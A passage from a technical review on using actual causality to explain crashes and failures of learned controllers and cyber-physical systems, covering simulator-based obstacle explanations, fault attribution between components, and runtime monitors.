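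A crash can have several sufficient explanations, so they also measured how early in the ranking the obstacles from all of them appeared. On a scale where higher is better, the average over all settings rose from 0.16 to 0.33 in LiteRacer and from 0.25 to 0.37 in MetaDrive. A random order would score about 0.25 if each explanation contained three obstacles and 0.17 if it contained five. Ranking by removal may therefore have been little better than guessing in LiteRacer, and so a weak baseline there.

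### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

Knowing which obstacles reproduce a crash does not tell engineers which ones to remove to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, meaning that they cause the crash on their own. Removing only obstacle 3 from the full scene does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents it, although those two alone would not cause it.

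They call a set of obstacles a necessary explanation if removing the whole set from the original scene changes the outcome and removing only part of it does not. In Halpern's 2015 terms, the presence of obstacles 1 and 3 is an actual cause of the crash, and each obstacle is part of that cause. The case resembles the crash in which the network failed to brake and the brakes had also failed.

Removing the obstacle that the car hits would always prevent that crash but would explain little, so in the experiments the researchers kept this obstacle in place and searched for other changes. They used the same 15 types of track with 15 to 19 obstacles. Guided search took fewer simulations than exhaustive search in every setting, but the difference varied widely. It took 97 simulations instead of 447 in one LiteRacer setting, but 324 instead of 340 in one MetaDrive setting.

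They then used necessary explanations to look for a similar scene in which the car avoids the original crash, by moving only the obstacles in the explanation. They compared this with moving obstacles at random and with DeCaF, a method that learns from earlier simulations which scenes are likely to succeed. On MetaDrive's straight tracks, with 100 simulations for each crash, the causal method found such a scene for 74 of 100 crashes, random search for 38 and DeCaF for 27. In LiteRacer, the causal method and random search both succeeded every time, but random search usually made larger changes. On a short, narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles and 400 simulations per crash, the average change was 0.42 for the causal method, 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search.

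The causal method is therefore good at finding small changes that alter the outcome, but the definition of a necessary explanation requires only that the car no longer fails in the same way. A car that avoids obstacle 6 and then hits obstacle 9 meets this condition, so engineers who want a safe scene must also check for other crashes.

Sufficient explanations need a similar check. Yaacov and colleagues suggest generating more examples of a rare failure by keeping the obstacles in a sufficient explanation and varying the rest. This can work, but the definition guarantees the crash only when the other obstacles are absent. In the example with five tied obstacles, 7, 8 and 9 reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track. But removing obstacle 0 from the full scene prevents the crash with 7, 8 and 9 still in place, presumably because the car takes a different line through the remaining obstacles.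 The verifier-based explanations of Bassan and colleagues give a stronger guarantee, because the network's output stays the same whatever values the other inputs take.

Engineers can use both kinds of explanation to choose new tests or training data. If many crashes involve two obstacles close together just after a bend, for example, they can add similar scenes to either. But these explanations don't show whether the car turned too late, turned too sharply or failed to slow down. To find the decision at fault, engineers would still have to replace individual commands in the crash and simulate the rest of the drive. The explanations also don't show how to change the network, and none of these experiments included retraining a controller to see whether the explanations helped.

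### What the two-layer model leaves out

The causal model behind all these explanations has only two layers, one for the obstacles and one for whether the original crash happens again. It has no variables for the car's position, sensor readings or commands, so none of these can appear in an explanation.

Because no obstacle in this structure depends on another, holding the others at their actual values, as Halpern's definition of actual causality allows, makes no difference. The definition then reduces to the but-for test applied to sets of obstacles. This is enough for overdetermined crashes, such as the one involving obstacles 1 and 3, but it cannot represent a backup that acts only when the main controller fails.

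The obstacles also have to be stationary. The position of a pedestrian who steps back when the car approaches depends on the car's earlier commands, and a model without time cannot represent that dependence. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate model would represent the order of events with extra variables and layers, but they left these out because the search would need much more computation.

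They also cite earlier work that applies actual causality to a system's trajectory but doesn't use responsibility to guide the search. Such an analysis can divide the recorded run into time intervals and treat each signal in each interval as a separate variable, much as in the causal model of Mountain Car. An investigator replaces part of a signal, such as the braking force between the fourth and fifth seconds, and checks whether the failure still happens.

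Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as its sensor detects an obstacle. The sensor's range is normally 24 m, but a low battery has just reduced it to 20 m. The car needs 25 m to stop, so it crashes. New brakes could slow the car at 9 m/s² and stop it in 22.2 m.

| Change | Sensor range | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | 25 m | crash |
| Charged battery | 24 m | 25 m | crash |
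| New brakes | 20 m | 22.2 m | crash |
| Charged battery and new brakes | 24 m | 22.2 m | stops |
| Longer-range sensor | 30 m | 25 m | stops |

The low battery and weak brakes together are one cause of the crash, and the short sensor range is another. This explanation is more useful to engineers than a list of obstacles because it identifies parts of the car they can change and can also show when each one mattered. For a car with a learned controller, the controller's steering command in each stretch could be one of the variables.

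For this extra detail, engineers have to choose the candidate variables, decide what values they may take and describe how they affect one another. If they leave out the sensor range, the analysis can report only the battery and the brakes. Adding variables or dividing time more finely also enlarges the search. A replaced stretch of signal may be physically impossible, for example if the car's speed jumps instantly.

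All this work depends on rerunning the same failure many times, which is rarely practical outside a simulator. Foster, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Causality-Driven Test Case Minimisation for Cyber-Physical Systems*, using an artificial pancreas and a water treatment plant that costs up to $350 an hour to run. Their failing tests are timed sequences of manipulations, such as forcing a valve open or faking a sensor reading, and many of the manipulations are irrelevant to the failure. An existing method removes one manipulation at a time and reruns the test to see whether the failure remains.

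Foster and colleagues first use statistics from existing logs to estimate how much each manipulation contributes to the failure, and remove those with no significant effect. If the shortened test no longer fails, they restore manipulations in order of estimated effect until it does. On average, their method was 17% more cost-efficient than the existing one for the pancreas, but only 2.8% more for the water plant, where the logs contained too little data to estimate the effects of more than half the manipulations. For the longest tests, it saved up to 18 hours and $6,300 per test. Because the statistics describe tendencies across many runs, they can suggest what mattered in a particular failure, but confirming it takes a rerun.

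## Why the link to actual causality came late and is still partial

In 2023, Lu and colleagues wrote that methods for explaining learned agents had "yet to connect to actual causality." By then, researchers had been looking for the causes of failures in computer-controlled systems for more than a decade, and the paper describes earlier work that applied actual causality to cyber-physical systems. An earlier study would contradict the statement only if it both used actual causality and explained a trained agent.

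### Blaming a component

Some of the earliest work came from runtime verification, the field that develops monitors. *Causality Analysis in Contract Violation* (Gössler et al., 2010) deals with liability. If several components broke their contracts before damage occurred, assigning liability requires establishing which breaches led to it.

Wang, Ayoub and colleagues (2013), in *A Causality Analysis Framework for Component-Based Real-Time Systems*, studied a pump that gives a patient a dose of painkiller at the press of a button. Its software consists of five tasks that exchange messages through three queues. Investigators can see the messages but not what happens inside the tasks. One run went as follows:

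1. At 8,500 ms, a patient's request for a dose enters the first queue.
2. At 8,503 ms, the routing task sends the alarm task a message that the drug reservoir is empty. It should have passed the request to the pump motor.
3. At 8,701 ms, the alarm task reads this message, but it sounds the alarm only at 9,760 ms, after its deadline.
4. The patient gets no dose.

Two tasks broke their specifications. To find which caused the failure, the method takes a set of faulty tasks and works out every run that the same inputs could have produced if those tasks had met their specifications. The set is a contributory cause if at least one of these runs meets the requirement, and a necessary cause if all of them do. Correcting the routing task gets the patient the dose, but correcting only the alarm task does not. Correcting both also works, but the method reports only minimal sets, so it identifies the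 routing task alone as the cause.

With these definitions, the method is a but-for test on sets of components. Unlike Halpern's definition, it does not let other events be held at their actual values, so it would not count a controller as a cause if a backup would otherwise have done the same work. But Wang and colleagues let investigators substitute another definition of a cause. A follow-up paper, Geoffroy and Gössler's *A Hybrid Approach to Causality Analysis*, describes an algorithm that derives the alternative runs.

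The analysis requires a specification for every component and assumes that the system can fail only if at least one component breaks its specification. An engineer wrote down what each of the pump's tasks should do, but a network trained to drive has no such description. Oleg Sokolsky and Insup Lee co-wrote both the 2013 and 2023 papers, so they knew of this work when they made their 2023 statement.

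### Causes in discrete and timed models

In 2019, Ibrahim and colleagues computed Halpern-Pearl causes with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. The backup example shows why such a solver suits the task. The learned controller brakes (L = 1), the backup does nothing (B = 0), and the car stops (S = 1). To test whether L = 1 is a cause of the stop, the solver looks for values that satisfy four conditions:

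L = 0
B = not L, or B = 0
S = L or B
S = 0

The second condition lets B either follow its equation or keep its actual value. The solver finds L = 0, B = 0 and S = 0, so the learned controller's braking satisfies AC2. The same choice applies to each additional variable, so nobody has to list the possible sets W.

This works only if every variable has finitely many values. Lu and colleagues point out that the models in this work contain events such as "the system is on autopilot mode", but a learned component usually has continuous inputs and outputs.

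Other researchers looked for causes that are patterns in time. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues introduced temporal causality in 2022 for reactive systems, which keep responding to inputs. An investigator compares the actual run with the most similar runs in which the pattern is absent. Suppose a car crashed after its sensor never reported an obstacle, and a single report in any of the first three steps would have made it brake in time. "No report in the first three steps" is then a cause of the crash. "No report in the whole run" is not a cause, because a report at the last step would have come too late. The 2022 work could check a proposed cause, and *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (2024) presents a way to construct one.

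*Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024) extends the approach to requirements with exact deadlines, written in the same logic as the pump's requirement. It models the system as timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. A cause is a finite set of events from the recorded run. To test a candidate cause, a program builds an automaton that can depart from the recording at those events and combines it with the normal behaviour of the system's components. The paper gives both a but-for definition of cause and one that allows other facts to be held fixed, as Halpern and Pearl do.

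Engineers write all these models by hand, so none of this work contradicts the 2023 statement. The clocks in a timed automaton represent only the passage of time, so a braking car's speed and position would need further approximation to fit into one.

### Causes of an agent's decisions

Work on Markov decision processes comes closer. A Markov decision process is a model that lists states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state after each action. Because these probabilities alone do not settle what a different action would have done in one particular run, *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) adds noise variables, so that

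next state = g(state, action, noise)

An investigator can keep the noise from one past run, change an action and recompute the outcome. This counterfactual method looks for a small number of changed actions that would have led to a better result, but it does not test whether a given action was an actual cause.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) uses causal models of the kind Halpern and Pearl defined. It arranges the variables in layers, each affecting only the next, with the event to be explained in the last layer. Investigators choose which variables to treat as possible causes and which as fixed context.

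This work is the best evidence against the 2023 statement, since it connects causal models to explanations of an agent's decisions a year earlier. But it starts from an explicit model of the decision process, which may be available for a planner or a small training task but not for a network that steers a car from camera images. The statement therefore needs a qualification for agents with such a model, though this work does little to weaken it for the black-box controllers that Lu and colleagues had in mind.

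### Monitors that report "causation"

*Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) appeared in the same year but addresses a different problem, although its title suggests that it links monitoring to causality. An ordinary online monitor reports the highest robustness value that the run can still achieve. This value can fall but never rise, so after one violation the monitor may not show that the system has recovered or failed again.

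Suppose a car must always keep a gap of at least 2 m, and the gap changes as follows:

| Time | Gap | Ordinary monitor | Causation distance | Label for this moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.5 m | 0.5 | 0.5 | irrelevant |
| 1 s | 1.8 m | −0.2 | −0.2 | violation |
| 2 s | 2.4 m | −0.2 | 0.4 | irrelevant |
| 3 s | 1.9 m | −0.2 | −0.1 | violation |

The ordinary monitor stays at −0.2 from the first violation on. The causation distance measures how far the latest reading is from contributing to a violation, so it shows the recovery at 2 s and the new violation at 3 s.

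Longer formulas require more bookkeeping. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a car whose speed exceeds 10 must start to slow within 5 time units. The speed rises above 10 at time 20, and the car has not slowed by time 30. The speed readings from 20 to 25 and the acceleration readings from 20 to 30 establish the violation. The car slows down between 30 and 35, so the monitor labels those moments irrelevant. The method is an online version of Ferrère, Maler and Nickovic's trace diagnostics, which find the part of a recording that establishes a verdict.

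It is also fast. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a Toyota engine's fuel controller and on an automatic transmission, neither of which is a learned controller. The more informative of their two monitors took an average of 15 to 81 milliseconds for a whole run, at most about twice as long as an ordinary monitor.

This relates the recorded readings to the truth of a formula without intervening on the system that produced them, so it is not causation in Halpern and Pearl's sense. None of the paper's 39 references is to Halpern or Pearl. When the gap falls to 1.8 m, the monitor identifies that reading, but it cannot identify the acceleration command that narrowed the gap, because commands do not appear in the formula.

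The literature is hard to search because papers use the same words for different concepts. Elimelech and colleagues describe a 2017 study of obstacle positions that uses "responsibility" for a sensitivity measure unrelated to the degree of responsibility in actual causality.

### How well the proposed reasons hold up

One possible reason the link came late is speed. A monitor has to produce a result within one control cycle, while searches for a cause often took hundreds of simulations. Even at one millisecond each, 400 simulations would take four of the braking car's control cycles.

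The figures are documented, but the claim that they kept the two fields apart is only an inference, and not a very convincing one. Speed explains why no backup controller waits for a causal analysis before it brakes. But an explanation can be worked out after a run has ended, as when Wang and colleagues analysed the pump's recordings. Speed therefore does not explain why researchers who explained finished runs made so little use of the theory.

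The mismatch between discrete causal models and continuous control is much better documented. Lu and colleagues say it is why the SAT-based method does not extend to learned components. Yaacov and colleagues call the restriction to obstacles that are either present or absent "a critical limitation" of the earlier work on obstacles. But the restriction lies in the algorithms, not the theory, since the definition that Lu and colleagues use allows a variable to have infinitely many values.

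Feedback loops raise a similar problem. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* accepts only models without cycles, on the grounds that two events cannot cause each other. Giving each time step its own variables removes the cycles but makes the model grow quickly. Ten seconds of the braking car, with a distance, a speed and a command at each of 100 time steps, would need 300 variables. Elimelech and colleagues give this growth as their reason for leaving time out.

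Lu and colleagues avoid the difficulty in another way, by treating the entries in a table of the controller's behaviour as variables. A cause in their model is therefore what the controller does whenever the system is in a certain cell, not what it did at one moment. This suits repair, since engineers can change a rule but not a past event. But if the car in Mountain Car passes through the same cell twice, the analysis cannot identify the second decision alone as the cause.

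Both Lu and colleagues and Elimelech and colleagues, who also assume that only the surroundings vary between runs, state that they need a simulator. That need explains why almost all the evidence comes from simulated machines. It explains less well why the link to actual causality came late, because a controller trained by reinforcement learning usually comes with the simulator it was trained in.

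Randomness is a more serious obstacle. Halpern suggests moving all of it into the context, so the rest of the model stays deterministic. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* argues that this limits the analysis when the agent's own actions are noisy, as when a motor delivers slightly more or less than the controller commanded.

Two further reasons fit the 2023 statement better, though both are inferences. The first is that explanation research mostly addressed other questions. Its methods vary the listener's beliefs, the plan or the specification, all of which engineers can study before the machine moves. The preference in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* for contrastive explanations over a full causal analysis fits this pattern, but it dates from 2026 and is only indirect evidence about earlier choices.

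The other reason is that a learned controller has no specification. Fault attribution asks what would have happened if a component had behaved correctly, but the correct behaviour of a trained network in each situation may be unknown. Lu and colleagues got around this by accepting as correct any table of commands with which the whole system succeeds. This makes the question answerable but also allows alternatives that have little in common with the original controller.

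### Separate groups, separate literatures

The researchers who now apply actual causality to learned controllers do not always cite one another's work either. Neither the paper by Elimelech and colleagues (21 references) nor the one by Yaacov and colleagues (25 references) cites the 2023 study by Lu and colleagues or the 2024 study by Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour. However, later work on stochastic systems from Bonakdarpour's group does cite the 2023 study.

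The gap in citations has led to inaccurate claims of priority. Elimelech and colleagues write that researchers had applied the framework in practice only to classifiers. Yaacov and colleagues call the Elimelech paper the first to explain failures of cyber-physical systems with actual causality. But Lu and colleagues had diagnosed a neural controller in Mountain Car three years before, and Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour had added a lunar lander. Elimelech and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 paper by Araujo, Chockler and others that applies actual causality to the trajectories of such systems. Yaacov and colleagues do not cite the Araujo paper, although Hana Chockler is an author of all three papers.

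A group may have known of a paper it did not cite, since conference papers have little room. But the groups use different versions of the definition of actual causality and different test systems, so their results are hard to compare. They could probably use each other's methods. Ranking the cells of the Mountain Car table by responsibility, as the London group does with obstacles, might have given Lu and colleagues a smaller cause. The obstacle models, in turn, lack the time-stamped variables that Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour use.

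### From an alarm to a better monitor

A system that joined the two fields would trace an alarm to its cause and use that cause to improve the monitor. However, condition AC1 requires the outcome to have happened, and if the backup controller works, there is no crash to explain. Engineers can either explain the override, which did happen, or simulate the drive without the backup and explain the simulated crash.

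In the Simplex example, the learned controller proposed full acceleration at 0 s and again at 0.1 s, and the decision module rejected the second proposal. If the controller had braked at 0 s, the module would have accepted full acceleration at 0.1 s. With the first proposal unchanged, it would also have accepted 1.8 m/s² at 0.1 s. Each full-acceleration proposal is therefore an actual cause of the override at 0.1 s.

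A controller that brakes once and then returns to full acceleration still triggers an override at 0.3 s. Changing the first command only delays the override, so that command is not a but-for cause of an override occurring at all. Engineers have to decide which outcome to explain, just as Elimelech and colleagues had to decide when two crashes count as the same.

Runtime assurance could also supply the specification that fault attribution needs: "never propose a command that takes the car out of the recoverable set". By this standard only the second proposal was a fault, because the car could still stop after the first. If engineers also set a limit on errors in the distance estimate and a deadline for the switch, they could use the pump method to divide the blame among the controller, the perception network and the decision module. This combination is a suggestion that still needs testing.

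| Step after an alarm | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Take over from the learned controller | backup controllers and safety filters | a backup for tasks such as Mountain Car |
| Record the run | logs of signals and messages | a record complete enough to rerun a real drive exactly |
| Find the component at fault | fault attribution between specified components | specifications for learned components |
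| Find the decision or obstacle | causal searches in simulators and logs | one search that covers both |
| Turn the cause into a condition to monitor | methods that fit formulas to recorded runs | a tested way to start from an actual cause |
| Check the new monitor | calibration, simulation and some proofs | evidence that it prevents further failures |

Even for conventional systems, researchers have not fully worked out how to trace an alarm to its cause. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues point out in *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations* that model-based diagnosis explains why a system deviates from its normal behaviour, which is not the same as explaining why it violated a requirement.

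Turning a cause into a new monitor is the least developed step. An actual cause is specific to one run, whereas a monitor has to work on future runs. Suppose the analysis identifies the cause as the decision to accelerate when the car was 30 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s. An alarm for any acceleration within 30 m of an obstacle would cover this case, but it would also go off at 5 m/s, when the car needs less than 2 m to stop. The engineers already knew before the analysis that the right condition compares the distance to the obstacle with the stopping distance.

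Causal analysis would add more where nobody knows the condition in advance, for example if a camera network misses obstacles when the sun is low. Engineers would have to collect several failures, confirm by simulation that they share this cause, fit a condition to them and count its false alarms on ordinary drives. The new monitor would then switch to the backup in situations where the learned controller used to keep control, so any error bounds calibrated on the old drives would have to be recalibrated.
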